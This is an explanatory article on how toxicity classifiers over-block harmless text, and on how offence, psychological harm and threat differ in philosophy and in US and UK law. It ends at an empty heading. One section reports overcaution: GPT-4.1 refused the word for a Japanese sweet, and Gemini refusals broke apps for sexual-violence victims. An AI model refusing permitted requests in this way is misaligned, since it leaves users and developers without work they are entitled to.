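# Over-blocking by toxicity classifiers: separating offence, psychological harm and threat

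## What toxicity classifiers do and where they are used

A toxicity classifier is a program that scores a piece of text, usually from 0 to 1, on how rude, abusive or harmful people would judge it to be. Newspapers use them to sort reader comments, and gaming platforms use them to warn or ban players. AI developers use them to decide what a model learns from, what users may ask it and what it may answer. The classifier's operator picks a threshold, and any text that scores at or above it counts as a violation. Over-blocking happens when the system stops text that the operator's own policy allows.

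Omar Al Zabir (2025), a developer using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, reported a case of over-blocking on Microsoft's support forum in *Violence high when prompt contains "Allahu akbar"*. Al Zabir had sent the sentence "Subhan'Allah how calmly he listens the Qur'an recitation. Allahu Akbar." Azure's filter rated it safe for hate, sexual content and self-harm, but gave it the highest severity for violence. The sentence passed without its last two words. Loosening the violence setting made no difference, and a volunteer moderator on the forum called the problem a known issue. The filter blocked the whole request, so the program got an error message instead of an answer, and the fix on offer was to delete an everyday expression of Muslim devotion. One complaint can show that two words are enough to block a harmless request, but not how often this happens.

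### The kinds of tool

The oldest tool is the word list, which checks each word against a list of banned ones and ignores the context. When the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology moved its 2020 conference online, the chat software came with such a list. Smithsonian magazine's *Hypersensitive Profanity Filter Censors 'Bone' at Paleontology Conference* reports that the filter starred out "bone", "pubic" and "stream", and turned the Hell Creek Formation, a famous fossil site, into "\*\*\*\* Creek Formation". It also removed the surname Wang but not Johnson, though both are slang for "penis". Word lists are still in use. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four filters for AI training data, and two of them were word lists.

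Small classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as toxic or not. *Apertus* (2025) describes how such classifiers were built for the language model of the same name. An existing multilingual model turned each document into a list of numbers, and a two-layer network for each language was trained on these to separate toxic documents from the rest. Detoxify, a widely used open classifier of this family, scores text on six dimensions of toxicity. These programs need little enough computing power to run over enormous collections of text.

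A moderation service is a classifier that a company runs on its own servers to score text that customers send over the internet. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide describes a free service that returns a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and graphic violence. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, which customers cannot freeze, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) criticises older services of this kind because their categories are fixed in training and they were not designed for long conversations with an AI.

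A guard model is a language model further trained to judge whether a prompt or response breaks a safety policy. *Opir* (2026) describes guard models as dominating the current generation of safety classifiers. Meta's Llama Guard, the first of these models, appeared in 2023 with six risk categories and a policy written out in the prompt. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy in plain language, and derives the probability of a violation from the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its next word. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a comparison of AI moderators, describes ShieldGemma as using a decision threshold of 0.5.

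The last option is to ask a general language model, without special training, whether a comment breaks the rules. Guard models are similar, since most are general models with further training. *Policy Over Purpose* compares each moderation model with a general counterpart to see what the specialisation adds. Some systems combine different kinds of classifier. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, runs Detoxify first and can pass unresolved cases to a general model.

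### Four places in the life of an AI system

Developers can filter toxic text out of a language model's training data before training. The Apertus team scored documents in nine languages and removed the 5% with the highest toxicity scores in each language. This method removes the same share of documents however toxic the collection is. *CuratorKIT* uses score thresholds instead. Its sample configuration keeps a text if its highest Detoxify score is below 0.1, removes it if the score is above 0.5, and can have a language model judge texts in between. Its developers recommend raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for clinical, legal or social-science material, because such text discusses sensitive subjects without being toxic.

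When a filter deletes a training document by mistake, no error message appears. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Google's Jigsaw unit, described one consequence in Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. People harass certain groups online so often that removing toxic text can also remove too much of the text that mentions those groups. A model trained on what remains may then treat "gay" or "Muslim" as a toxic word.

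Once the model is running, a classifier can check what users send to it. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the system that blocked Al Zabir's sentence. Separate classification models rate each prompt as safe, low, medium or high in four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm), and by default the system blocks anything rated medium or high. A blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error.

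The same classifiers check the model's output. If they flag a finished answer, the user normally gets no text, only a marker reading "content_filter". If the answer is being streamed, it stops partway. With OpenAI's moderation service, by contrast, the model generates its answer as usual, and the application receives the scores with it and decides what to do. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, because the classifier may flag a model's refusal to help with a weapon for mentioning the weapon.

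Classifiers also grade models in safety tests. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, consists of half-sentences chosen to provoke a model into saying something toxic. A classifier then scores the model's continuations. *ExpGuard* (2026) lists several guard models that exist mainly for grading, including MD-Judge and the two HarmBench classifiers. Although a mistaken flag in a test blocks nobody, it makes a model look more harmful than it is and gives its developers a reason to train away harmless behaviour.

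The same classifier can be used both to filter a model's training data and to evaluate the trained model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), a study of ways to make models less toxic, includes a baseline that replaces training examples scoring above 0.25 on Detoxify and then uses Detoxify to grade the resulting model. The paper acknowledges this overlap and calls it the best case for the filter, but such a test cannot reveal mistakes that the filter and the grader share.

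### Counting the errors

Suppose a newspaper receives 1,000 comments, of which 50 break its rules, and a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 sorts them as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 57 | 893 | 950 |
| Total | 97 | 903 | 1,000 |

The 57 acceptable comments that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 10 violations it missed are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable comments that the classifier flags, here 57 of 950, or 6%. The miss rate is the share of violations it fails to flag, 10 of 50, or 20%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 40 of 97, or about 41%. Researchers often report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of violations caught. F1 is useful for ranking tools. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example,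 presents a compact classifier that scores within 1.7 F1 points of the best guard model on prompts, although the guard models in the comparison are 23 to 90 times larger. But F1 is a poor guide to over-blocking, because two tools with the same F1 can make quite different mistakes.

Notice that a false-positive rate of 6% sounds tolerable, and yet more than half of the flags in the table are wrong. The reason is that acceptable comments are so much more common. If *v* is the share of all texts that violate the policy, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

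precision = *v*(1 − *m*) / [*v*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *v*)*f*].

When 5% of comments are violations, precision is the 41% given above. If only 0.5% are violations and the classifier's error rates stay the same, precision drops to about 6%. An operator whose comment section is nearly all civil can therefore learn very little from precision measured on a test set that is half toxic.

Measured precision can also be low. Stranisci and colleagues asked annotators whether they would remove sentences from web pages. The annotators would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the training-data filters had flagged, so by their judgment the filters' precision was under 12%. The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so this figure does not apply to the web as a whole.

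Raising the threshold removes both correct and incorrect flags, so the false-positive rate falls while the miss rate rises or, at best, stays the same. Only a better classifier can lower both rates. Not every false positive leads to over-blocking. A mistaken flag removes the comment if it triggers deletion, but causes only a delay if it sends the comment to a human moderator's queue.

### When the model itself refuses

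When a user gets no answer, the cause may not be a classifier, because language models also learn in training to decline some requests themselves. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, described what looks like such a case. With all of Azure's content filters switched off, GPT-4.1 responded to the single word どら焼き (dorayaki, a Japanese sweet) with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request." The same word went through when written in a slightly different mix of Japanese scripts. A moderator on Microsoft's forum said the cause was likely the model's own refusal behaviour rather than the filter. The moderator was judging from the symptoms, but the apology Yoshioka received does differ from the error code and list of category ratings that Al Zabir received.

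Classifier blocks and model refusals also have different remedies. An operator can raise a classifier's threshold, rewrite the policy it applies or replace it. A refusal comes from the model's training, so an operator who doesn't change models can do little except reword the request or add instructions. Testers also need to count blocks and refusals separately, because a classifier's false-positive rate doesn't measure how often the model behind it refuses. WildGuard, a guard model from the Allen Institute, detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals as separate tasks.

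From outside, it can be hard to tell whether a filter blocked a response or the model refused to give one. In May 2025, an update to Google's Gemini appeared to make the adjustable safety settings useless, and Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* reported that applications dealing with sexual violence stopped working properly. One of the affected developers, Jack Darcy of Brisbane, was building a platform for victims. Loosening a filter does not stop a model from refusing, so a developer may spend a long time adjusting the filter when the problem is the model's refusal.

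### Perspective API and its closure

For most of a decade, the standard tool in this field was Perspective API, a free moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 for comment sections and designed its main score to identify rude or disrespectful comments likely to make people leave a discussion. Jigsaw (2021) announced that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. The New York Times used the scores to sort comments for its moderators and to approve those most likely to pass moderation. Coral, Vox Media's commenting platform, showed commenters a warning before they posted, and in one controlled study 40% of users changed their comment in response. The gaming platform FACEIT issued warnings and bans based on the score and let users appeal to a human.

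Researchers and AI companies then adopted Perspective. According to Vasserman, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all used it to help grade their models' output and reduce harmful training data. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 61 used it to grade language models, 29 to filter training data, and 50 to measure the tone of online discussion. People chose Perspective largely for its price, speed and coverage of 18 languages, and later mainly because everyone else had used it.

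The service shuts down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind and Jigsaw's move to other problems. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration.

Everyone who still relies on Perspective therefore needs a substitute within weeks, and the substitutes do not measure the same thing. Detoxify, which covers seven languages, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it uses Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's service has its own thirteen categories, and Hartmann and colleagues object that its model can change without a change of name. With guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, whoever writes the policy prompt decides what counts as toxic. On the support forum for the discussion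 software Discourse, the thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* points users towards general language models, which can follow each community's own rules but depend on how well those rules are written.

A newspaper that approves comments below a certain Perspective score cannot keep the same threshold when it switches to another classifier, because that threshold may let through more abuse or block more harmless comments. Perspective's own scores also changed when Jigsaw retrained it, and researchers who then rescored one benchmark got a different ranking of 37 language models.

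Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both has a clear definition of what it measures and stays unchanged long enough for others to repeat a measurement. They argue this in a position paper and did not test Perspective's successors. They also concede that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, while closed competitors have not had the same scrutiny. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which others can use to compare a replacement with the original.

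## How offence, psychological harm and threat differ

Jigsaw built Perspective to catch comments that drive people away, but people leave for different reasons. A comment may disgust them, it may be the fortieth cruel message that week, or it may make them afraid that someone will come to their house. Philosophers and courts treat these as separate problems with separate tests, and most of the tests turn on facts that don't appear in the words of the message. (Lawyers also use "offence" for any crime. Below, "offence" always means the affront, and "crime" the legal wrong.)

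### Offence

In *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg (1988) asked when a state may forbid conduct. John Stuart Mill had answered that it may do so only to prevent harm to others. Feinberg defined harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, meaning the things whose condition leaves that person better or worse off. He added offence, which he considered less serious than harm, as a separate ground for prohibition and devoted a volume to it, *Offense to Others*, first published in 1985. In his view, preventing shock, disgust or revulsion is always a reason to prohibit conduct, though other reasons may outweigh it.

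Feinberg's list of offended states, assigned for discussion in an MIT OpenCourseWare philosophy course, includes disgust, irritation, embarrassment, shame, boredom and some kinds of anger and fear. Nearly everybody dislikes these states, but they usually pass and leave the person no worse off. Feinberg imagined a bus ride on which the other passengers do one revolting or embarrassing thing after another. In one case, a couple has sex across the aisle. You get off with your health, money and job intact, so nobody has harmed you. You may still have a fair complaint, because you couldn't escape the sight without giving up your ride.

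Feinberg borrowed his method from the law of nuisance, under which courts deal with a neighbour's noise or smells. He considered how strong the offence was, how long it lasted, how easily people could avoid it and whether they had knowingly risked it. Against these he weighed how much the conduct mattered to the person doing it and to everyone else, and whether that person could have done it elsewhere. A gory film passes this test more easily in a cinema than on a screen in a railway station. He gave little weight to the reactions of unusually sensitive people. He also thought nuisance a poor model for what he called profound offence, which people can't avoid by looking away. An example is the outrage they feel on merely learning that someone has mistreated a corpse.

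Survey evidence from Britain fits the idea that audience and setting decide whether words offend. For Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), the research firm Ipsos surveyed 4,289 adults and held 24 focus groups and 10 long interviews. People judged a programme by its content, how it was broadcast, who was speaking and why. They minded swearing less than discriminatory language, and minded it even less after 9 pm, when children are less likely to be watching. They accepted common religious expressions as exclamations more readily than language aimed at religious groups, but regarded some racial terms as harmful at any hour. The study covers only broadcasting and video-on-demand, where viewers can choose a channel and a time, a choice that people opening a private message don't have.

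The setting can also remove the offence altogether. In a January 2026 debate, Lord Blencathra, a Conservative peer who has multiple sclerosis, said his consultant had wanted to check "how spastic" he was (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). After years of treatment, he received a text on the morning of the debate reminding him of an appointment at a hospital's "spasticity walk-in clinic". Although "spastic" is a cruel insult in a British playground, doctors use it to describe a muscle condition that they measure and treat.

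Regulating offence may increase it. In *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, the philosopher Robert Mark Simpson (2018) grants Feinberg's premise that being offended can impair a person's liberty much as a nuisance does, but argues that rules against offence can teach people to take offence more readily. Baroness Fox of Buckley made a political version of this argument in the Lords debate, saying that students now complain of "harassment, alarm and distress", a phrase from the statute book, when they merely disagree with a lecturer. These arguments rest on principle and anecdote, so the size of the effect remains unknown. Even so, an operator that removes offensive posts shouldn't assume that its users' tolerance will stay the same.

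### Psychological harm

Feinberg's definition of harm covers setbacks to mental health, which can last for years. An inoffensive message can cause such harm. A note that reads "Thinking of you" is pleasant from an aunt but can be very damaging from a former partner who has sent it every night for two years. Judging whether a message is likely to cause harm therefore requires knowing who sent it, how many came before it and the state of the person receiving it.

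The case of Billy Counterman, which reached the US Supreme Court in 2023, shows how little the wording of each message may matter. Counterman, who has a diagnosed mental illness, sent Facebook messages over several years to a singer identified in court papers as C.W. According to FIRE's *Counterman v. Colorado*, he believed they were in conversation, but she never replied. Some of his messages were banal, and one told her to die. PastPaperHero's study guide *Counterman v. Colorado, 600 U.S. 66 (2023)* reports that C.W. became afraid, avoided being alone, turned down social engagements and cancelled performances before she went to the police.

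Colorado charged him under a stalking law. According to PastPaperHero, the prosecution had to show that he had repeatedly contacted C.W. in a way that would seriously distress a reasonable person, and that she had suffered such distress. None of those elements requires vulgar or violent language. A moderator reading the banal messages one by one would have had no reason to remove them.

The Law Commission, the independent body that advises on law reform in England and Wales, sorted the harm caused by abusive messages into five groups, listed in SCL's *Law Commission proposes changes to communication offences*: psychological and emotional harm, physiological harm (including self-harm and suicide), exclusion from public online space, economic harm, and harm to society. Its *Modernising Communications Offences* (2021) concluded that psychological harm was the "common denominator" of online abuse.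 The number of messages matters too. In a pile-on, many people send hostile messages to one victim, who has to read all of them, even though each participant may write only a single mild sentence.

Legal thresholds for psychological harm vary, and some are low. The Law Commission settled on "serious distress", which Wiggin's *Law Commission proposes reforms to communications offences to target serious harms* traces to existing crimes such as those in the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. One evening of severe distress might meet that standard even if it did no lasting damage to the person's mental health. The false-message crime that Parliament later created refers to "non-trivial psychological or physical harm", which sounds lower still. So two policies can both prohibit "psychological harm" and disagree about many messages that upset people badly for a short time.

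### Hurt feelings and dignity

Hate speech is hard to classify as offence, psychological harm or threat. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron defends laws against it, but in *Hate Speech and Free Speech, Part Two* (2012) he calls protecting people from offence and annoyance a bad reason for such laws. He defends them on the grounds of dignity, meaning a person's basic social status as an ordinary member of society in good standing. His book *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) contrasts a newspaper cartoon of a religious leader as a terrorist with a defamatory attack on a whole minority. He thinks the law should not ban the cartoon, even though it may offend believers deeply. Defaming the minority undermines what he calls assurance, its members' confidence that others will treat them justly when they go out to work, shop or take their children to school.

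Waldron's central example is a sign that urges people not to serve or speak to Muslims, which a Muslim father and his children pass in the street. John Paul Stevens, a retired Supreme Court justice, pointed out in his review of the book for *The New York Review of Books* that the sign threatens nobody. Waldron's case against it also doesn't depend on how upset the children are. The sign could make the family's position worse even if no Muslim ever saw it but local shopkeepers did. *Offence and Defence* (2012), a post on the Canadian law blog *Double Aspect*, says that hurt feelings more or less define offence. An attack on a person's dignity will naturally hurt their feelings too, but the hurt is not what makes it an attack.

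The line is subtle, even by the blog's account, particularly where people's beliefs are a large part of who they are. Mockery of a prophet can feel to a believer like a statement about believers. Waldron worries that others will use his argument to justify wider restrictions than he wants. American courts don't accept dignity as a ground for banning speech, so the sign in his example would be lawful there. But if he is right about why the sign is wrong, measuring offence, psychological harm and threat will not fully capture hate speech. Enforcing a policy against hate speech also requires judging whether the text attacks people's standing because of a protected characteristic.

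### When American courts find a threat

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most offensive speech and much hateful speech, but not "true threats". Courts have defined these threats case by case over more than fifty years. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the law professor Clay Calvert (2023) treats that slow development as typical of exceptions to the amendment.

The first important case concerned Robert Watts, who told a 1966 rally against the Vietnam War draft that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction in 1969, calling the remark political hyperbole and noting that it was conditional and that the listeners had laughed. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court described true threats as statements by which a speaker means to communicate a serious intention to commit unlawful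 violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the violence, because the fear is damaging either way.

These cases left it unclear what the speaker had to know. Anthony Elonis had posted violent verses about his estranged wife on Facebook and called them rap lyrics. In 2015 the Court overturned his conviction because the jury had considered only how a reasonable person would read the posts. But it based the decision on the wording of a federal statute and did not decide what the First Amendment requires.

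The Colorado trial court in Counterman's case applied an objective standard and found that a reasonable person would consider his messages threatening, according to the official summary from the U.S. Courts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the state must also show that the speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening, and that recklessness is enough. LegiSource's *U.S. Supreme Court Extends First Amendment Rights While Limiting Colorado Law* (2024), written by the state legislature's lawyers, explains recklessness here as knowing that others could take the statements as threatening violence and sending them anyway. The Supreme Court set aside the judgment against Counterman and returned the case to Colorado.

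Justice Elena Kagan's opinion distinguishes whether a message is a threat, which depends on what it conveys to the recipient, from whether the state may punish the sender, which also depends on the sender's state of mind. The Court required proof of that state of mind to protect lawful speech, because people who fear a mistaken prosecution may keep quiet about things they are entitled to say. It knew that some people who had sent frightening messages would go free. In classifier terms, the justices accepted a higher miss rate in exchange for fewer false positives.

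Deleting a message is a much milder penalty than prison, so a platform has less need than a criminal court to establish what the writer knew. It can reasonably ask only whom the message addresses, what it means to that person and whether they would have reason to believe it. Even those questions require context. Watts's sentence, written down on its own, names a target and mentions a rifle but leaves out the laughter that followed.

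### From "grossly offensive" to harmful in Britain

British criminal law, by contrast, relied heavily on offence for a long time. The Scottish Government's *Independent review of hate crime legislation in Scotland* describes how section 127 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to send a message over a public network that is "grossly offensive" or of an indecent, obscene or menacing character. These categories describe the content, so a prosecutor need not show that the message harmed anyone or was likely to.

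The word "menacing" was also difficult to apply. In January 2010 Paul Chambers, annoyed that snow had closed his local airport, joked on Twitter that he would blow it sky high if it didn't reopen in time for his trip. The airport's security staff did not regard the post as a credible threat, but a court convicted him. The High Court quashed the conviction in 2012, two and a half years after the post, reasoning that a message is not menacing if it creates no fear in the people likely to read it.

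In 2021 the Law Commission proposed replacing tests of a message's content with a test of its consequences. RPC's *Law Commission publishes reforms targeting serious harm arising from online abuse* lists three elements: the message had to be likely to harm a likely audience, the sender had to intend such harm, and the sender had to lack a reasonable excuse. Contributing to a matter of public interest could provide that excuse, and media articles were exempt. Higson-Bliss's *Prosecuting Communication Offences*, which examines the phrases "likely harm" and "likely audience", traces the idea to New Zealand's Harmful Digital Communications Act 2015. The likely audience is obvious for a private message, but for a public post it could be almost anyone, including people far more fragile than the writer had in mind.

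The government accepted the proposal in February 2022 in a letter from the minister Chris Philp (2022), *Government interim response to the Law Commission’s Modernising Communications Offences report*. The Law Commission welcomed this and said that the law would no longer criminalise messages just for being grossly offensive, without considering whether harm was likely or intended. The Free Speech Union's *The Law Commission’s Proposals* urged ministers either to repeal the old crimes without replacing them or to amend the new one heavily. Some Conservative politicians also objected to legislating for hurt feelings, and in November 2022 the government dropped the harm-based crime from its Online Safety Bill.

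The new crime was meant to replace the old ones, so when the government withdrew it, it kept the old ones. Critics had attacked the new crime's harm test as too broad, but withdrawing it preserved the "grossly offensive" test, under which the prosecution need not prove any likelihood of harm.

Two narrower proposals did become law, taking effect on 31 January 2024 (Antoniou, 2024, *New communications offences enacted by the Online Safety Act 2023*). Section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it a crime to send, without a reasonable excuse, information that one knows to be false, intending it to cause non-trivial psychological or physical harm to a likely audience. The section does not cover true messages, even those sent to hurt someone.

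Section 181 deals with threats. The message must convey a threat of death or serious harm, which means grievous bodily harm, rape, assault by penetration or serious financial loss. The sender must have intended that someone encountering the message would fear that the threat would be carried out, or have been reckless about it. The message need not be rude, and the sender need not have meant to carry out the threat. The maximum sentence is five years. Parliament adopted recklessness in the same year as the American justices, though section 181 also covers financial threats. Someone who uses a financial threat to back up a reasonable demand, as creditors do, has a defence. In a later article, Higson-Bliss argues that both new offences are flawed and won't solve many of the problems with the earlier laws.

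Section 181 still had this wording in July 2026. The older crimes have attracted more argument. In January 2026 Lord Moynihan of Chelsea proposed repealing section 127 and removing "abusive or insulting" from much of public order law, to draw the line at a threat of imminent violence. The minister, Lord Hanson of Flint, refused, telling the Lords that police and courts knew the existing terms and that these allowed officers to step in early, according to Westminster Brief's record. Lord Moynihan withdrew the amendment.

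Lord Macdonald of River Glaven, a former chief prosecutor, reviewed public order and hate crime law for the government. The government's *Independent Review of Public Order and Hate Crime Legislation* (2025) describes that law as complex and seemingly inconsistent in its application. Lord Macdonald delivered his findings on 29 May 2026. The Free Speech Union's *Major policing reforms delayed until Autumn as Labour changes its leader* (2026) reported in July that the Cabinet Office had delayed publishing them during the change of prime minister.

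Big Brother Watch's *Campaigners urge Burnham to review UK’s “anti free speech laws”* (2026) reports more than 62,000 arrests for communications crimes over five years, at least 18,500 charges and 12,292 convictions, or about one conviction for every five arrests. Big Brother Watch campaigns against these laws, and an arrest without a conviction isn't always a mistake, since victims withdraw and evidence goes missing.

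Big Brother Watch reported that Cumbria's police arrested people at about 14 times the rate of the neighbouring Northumbria force. People in the two areas are unlikely to differ that much in what they write, so the gap suggests that the forces interpreted the same vague terms very differently.

### The same distinctions in nine sentences

The messages below are invented, and the verdicts follow from the tests above. The words in brackets supply the setting.

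| Message and setting | Offence | Psychological harm | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bloody printer has eaten my sodding report." (to a colleague) | Slight, if any | No | No |
| "The bloody printer has eaten my sodding report." (on a children's programme) | Yes | No | No |
| "We all have a nicer time when you stay at home." (every evening, from former friends to a lonely teenager) | Mild | Likely | No |
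| "The tests show that the illness has come back." (from a doctor) | No | Distress, with good reason to cause it | No |
| "Lovely garden. I'll call on Thursday, when your husband is away." (from a man she has told to stay away) | Little | Possible | Yes |
| "I'm going to murder that lasagne." (in a family chat) | No | No | No |
| "My sister beat me at chess again. I'll strangle her." (to a friend of both) | No | No | No |
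| "People of your faith would be happier in another town." (on a shop door) | Likely | Possible | No |
| "Give my bike back by Friday or I'll break your arm, you muppet." (from a neighbour who has hit him before) | Yes | Possible | Yes |

The crudest sentence in the table does no harm, while the message about Thursday, one of the politest, is a threat, though a gardener could send the same words without frightening anyone. The doctor's message will probably cause the most distress, and cases like it are why the Law Commission's test also required intent and the lack of a reasonable excuse. The notice on the shop door is the kind of case Waldron is concerned with. Its main fault is that it tells a group of people they don't belong, which none of the three columns records.

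A classifier that receives a single sentence has only the words in quotation marks, not those in brackets. It can make a reasonable guess about the lasagne example because people seldom threaten food. In the garden and lonely teenager examples, the sentence alone doesn't justify a confident answer.

### The objection that the three overlap

Some legal scholars think this division is too neat, because slurs and threats injure people as well as offend or frighten them. Richard Delgado argued in "Words That Wound" (1982) that racial insults do psychological damage and that victims should be able to sue for it. In "Public Response to Racist Speech" (1989), Mari Matsuda described the reported effects of racist hate messages on their targets, such as fear, a racing pulse, nightmares, post-traumatic stress and suicide. Some targets leave their jobs or homes to avoid more messages. On this view,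 people who call a slur "merely offensive" are judging it from the standpoint of someone it was never aimed at.

The same message can fall into more than one category. C.W. suffered fear and distress from the same messages, and Colorado prosecuted Counterman under a law about distress, while the Supreme Court analysed the case as one about threats. The neighbour's demand for his bike is marked "yes" in two columns of the table and "possible" in the third. A scheme that assigns each message to only one category will therefore misdescribe many of the worst messages.

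A message can belong to two categories without the categories being the same. The Colorado jury had to consider repetition and distress, while the question for the justices was what Counterman understood about the threatening nature of his words, and the two inquiries could have had different outcomes. Delgado's proposal also sets limits. The plaintiff would have to prove that the defendant addressed the words to them and intended to demean them by reference to race, that they understood the words that way, and that a reasonable person would recognise a racial insult. These conditions would exclude a historian who quotes a slur in a lecture and a victim who repeats one when reporting abuse.

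The accounts Matsuda collected show that racist messages can cause serious injury, but they don't establish how often a single insult does so or that every text containing a slur carries the same risk.

The objection is stronger for threats, because a group's history can turn an insult or a symbol into a threat. In *Virginia v. Black*, the Supreme Court held that a state may ban burning a cross with intent to intimidate, because the Ku Klux Klan had a long record of following cross burnings with violence. Yet most of the justices would not let Virginia treat the burning alone as proof of that intent, since the Klan also burned crosses at its own rallies. So even with that history, the justices still considered whom the act addressed and what it meant to those people.

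Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat peer, gave the Lords a practical reason to keep a broad category. A stranger at a railway station had abused her and aimed a kick at her. Lord Moynihan thought the kick was plainly a threat of violence, so the police could have acted even under his amendment. Brinton replied that officers had told her otherwise, because the woman could have claimed she was only dancing around the wheelchair. They could record the incident because the conduct was abusive and insulting. A rule against insults can sometimes cover threatening conduct when the threat itself is hard to prove.

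A single merged category will also catch people who threatened nobody. Baroness Fox described the arrest of an autistic 16-year-old in August 2023 for telling a police officer that she looked like her "lesbian nana". The girl's mother said it was a literal observation about a grandmother who is a lesbian. Police held the girl for 20 hours and brought no charges. Fox complained in the same debate that "harm" had grown so broad that one could call any speech harmful. Her complaint doesn't rebut Matsuda's argument, which relies on examples far more serious than the girl's remark. But it does identify a problem with merging the categories because they overlap, since evidence of injury from the worst messages then counts against the mildest. Keeping the tests separate, and letting a message meet more than one, avoids this. The bike message can count as both an insult and a threat, while the girl's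 remark would count as a threat or as harm only if its own facts met that test.

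## The categories in content policies

Whether a flag is mistaken depends on what the operator wanted the classifier to catch. The companies behind the main classifiers publish lists of categories, usually defining each in a sentence or two. Hardly any of these lists separate offence, psychological harm and threat as courts do. Going by their wording, "I'll break your arm" is harassment on one list, violence on another and a non-violent crime on a third.

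### The published lists

OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen categories in six groups: harassment, hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and "illicit" advice, such as how to shoplift. Each group has a general category and one or two narrower ones. The hate group, for example, includes "hate/threatening". Microsoft's Azure filter has only four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. But Microsoft gives a description and an example sentence for every severity level in each.

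ShieldGemma also has four categories. Google's *Model Page* lists them as sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. The page's Japanese and Chinese editions, *モデルページ* and *模型頁面:ShieldGemma*, reproduce the English guidelines used in ShieldGemma's prompts.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, wrote its list of hazards for grading chatbots. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out the twelve hazards in the AILuminate test, from violent crimes to medical advice without a disclaimer. Llama Guard 4 follows the same scheme, and Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists two more categories, false election information and the abuse of code-running tools, for a total of fourteen. The prompt for an NVIDIA guard model divides abuse more finely, with hate, harassment, threat and profanity as separate categories.

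Meta's rules for its social networks are much longer, because they deal with what people do to each other and have to allow for who the target is. The relevant policies are *Violence and incitement*, *Bullying and harassment* and *Hateful conduct*. Meta employs more than 15,000 human reviewers, who can look at facts that a text classifier never receives.

The table shows where each list puts the three problems.

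| List | Offence | Psychological harm | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Insults, under harassment; nothing for swearing | Self-harm; bullying only as harassment | Under harassment or hate |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | Insults, under hate; vulgarity, under sexual content | Self-harm; bullying, under hate, violence and self-harm | Under violence, or under hate if aimed at an identity group |
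| Google's ShieldGemma | Abuse of a person, under harassment; nothing for swearing | Suicide instructions, under dangerous content; bullying, under harassment | Under harassment |
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | None | Self-harm only | Under non-violent crimes |
| MLCommons' AILuminate | None | Self-harm; psychological abuse, under non-violent crimes | Under non-violent crimes |
| NVIDIA's guard prompt | Profanity | Suicide and self-harm; harassment | Threat |
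| Meta's platform rules | Cursing at private individuals; insults to protected groups | Repeated contact, mass harassment, urging suicide | A separate policy |

### Rudeness

Llama Guard and AILuminate have no category for plain rudeness. A chatbot that called a user's poem worthless would not be marked down for it in the AILuminate test. The full standard behind the test explicitly permits responses that demean people for their profession, politics or criminal record.

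An insult could fall under harassment on OpenAI's list, but OpenAI defines harassment circularly, as content that expresses, incites or promotes "harassing language towards any target". The definition does not specify how unpleasant a remark has to be. The complaint about the bloody printer should pass, since a printer is presumably not a target.

Microsoft's documentation for Azure places insulting language at three severity levels. Its example of low-severity hate is "I hate you! You are so stupid." Its description of medium severity includes insults, and vulgar language aimed at a specific individual appears under high. The default setting blocks content rated medium or higher, so whether an ordinary insult gets through depends on which description one follows.

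Only the NVIDIA list has a category for profanity itself. It would be correct to flag the printer sentence under that category, but the operator would still have to decide whether swearing matters. It matters on a children's programme, but in an office chat, blocking the sentence would be over-blocking even though the flag was correct.

Anyone replacing Perspective should know about this gap, because Perspective's main toxicity score covered rudeness in general. A newspaper that moves from Perspective to Llama Guard will stop measuring incivility, though that may suit it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes toxicity as broader than hate speech because it includes offensive language that targets no particular group. Perspective also returned separate scores for insult, profanity and threat, but Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw never explained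 how these related to the main score.

### Distress and self-harm

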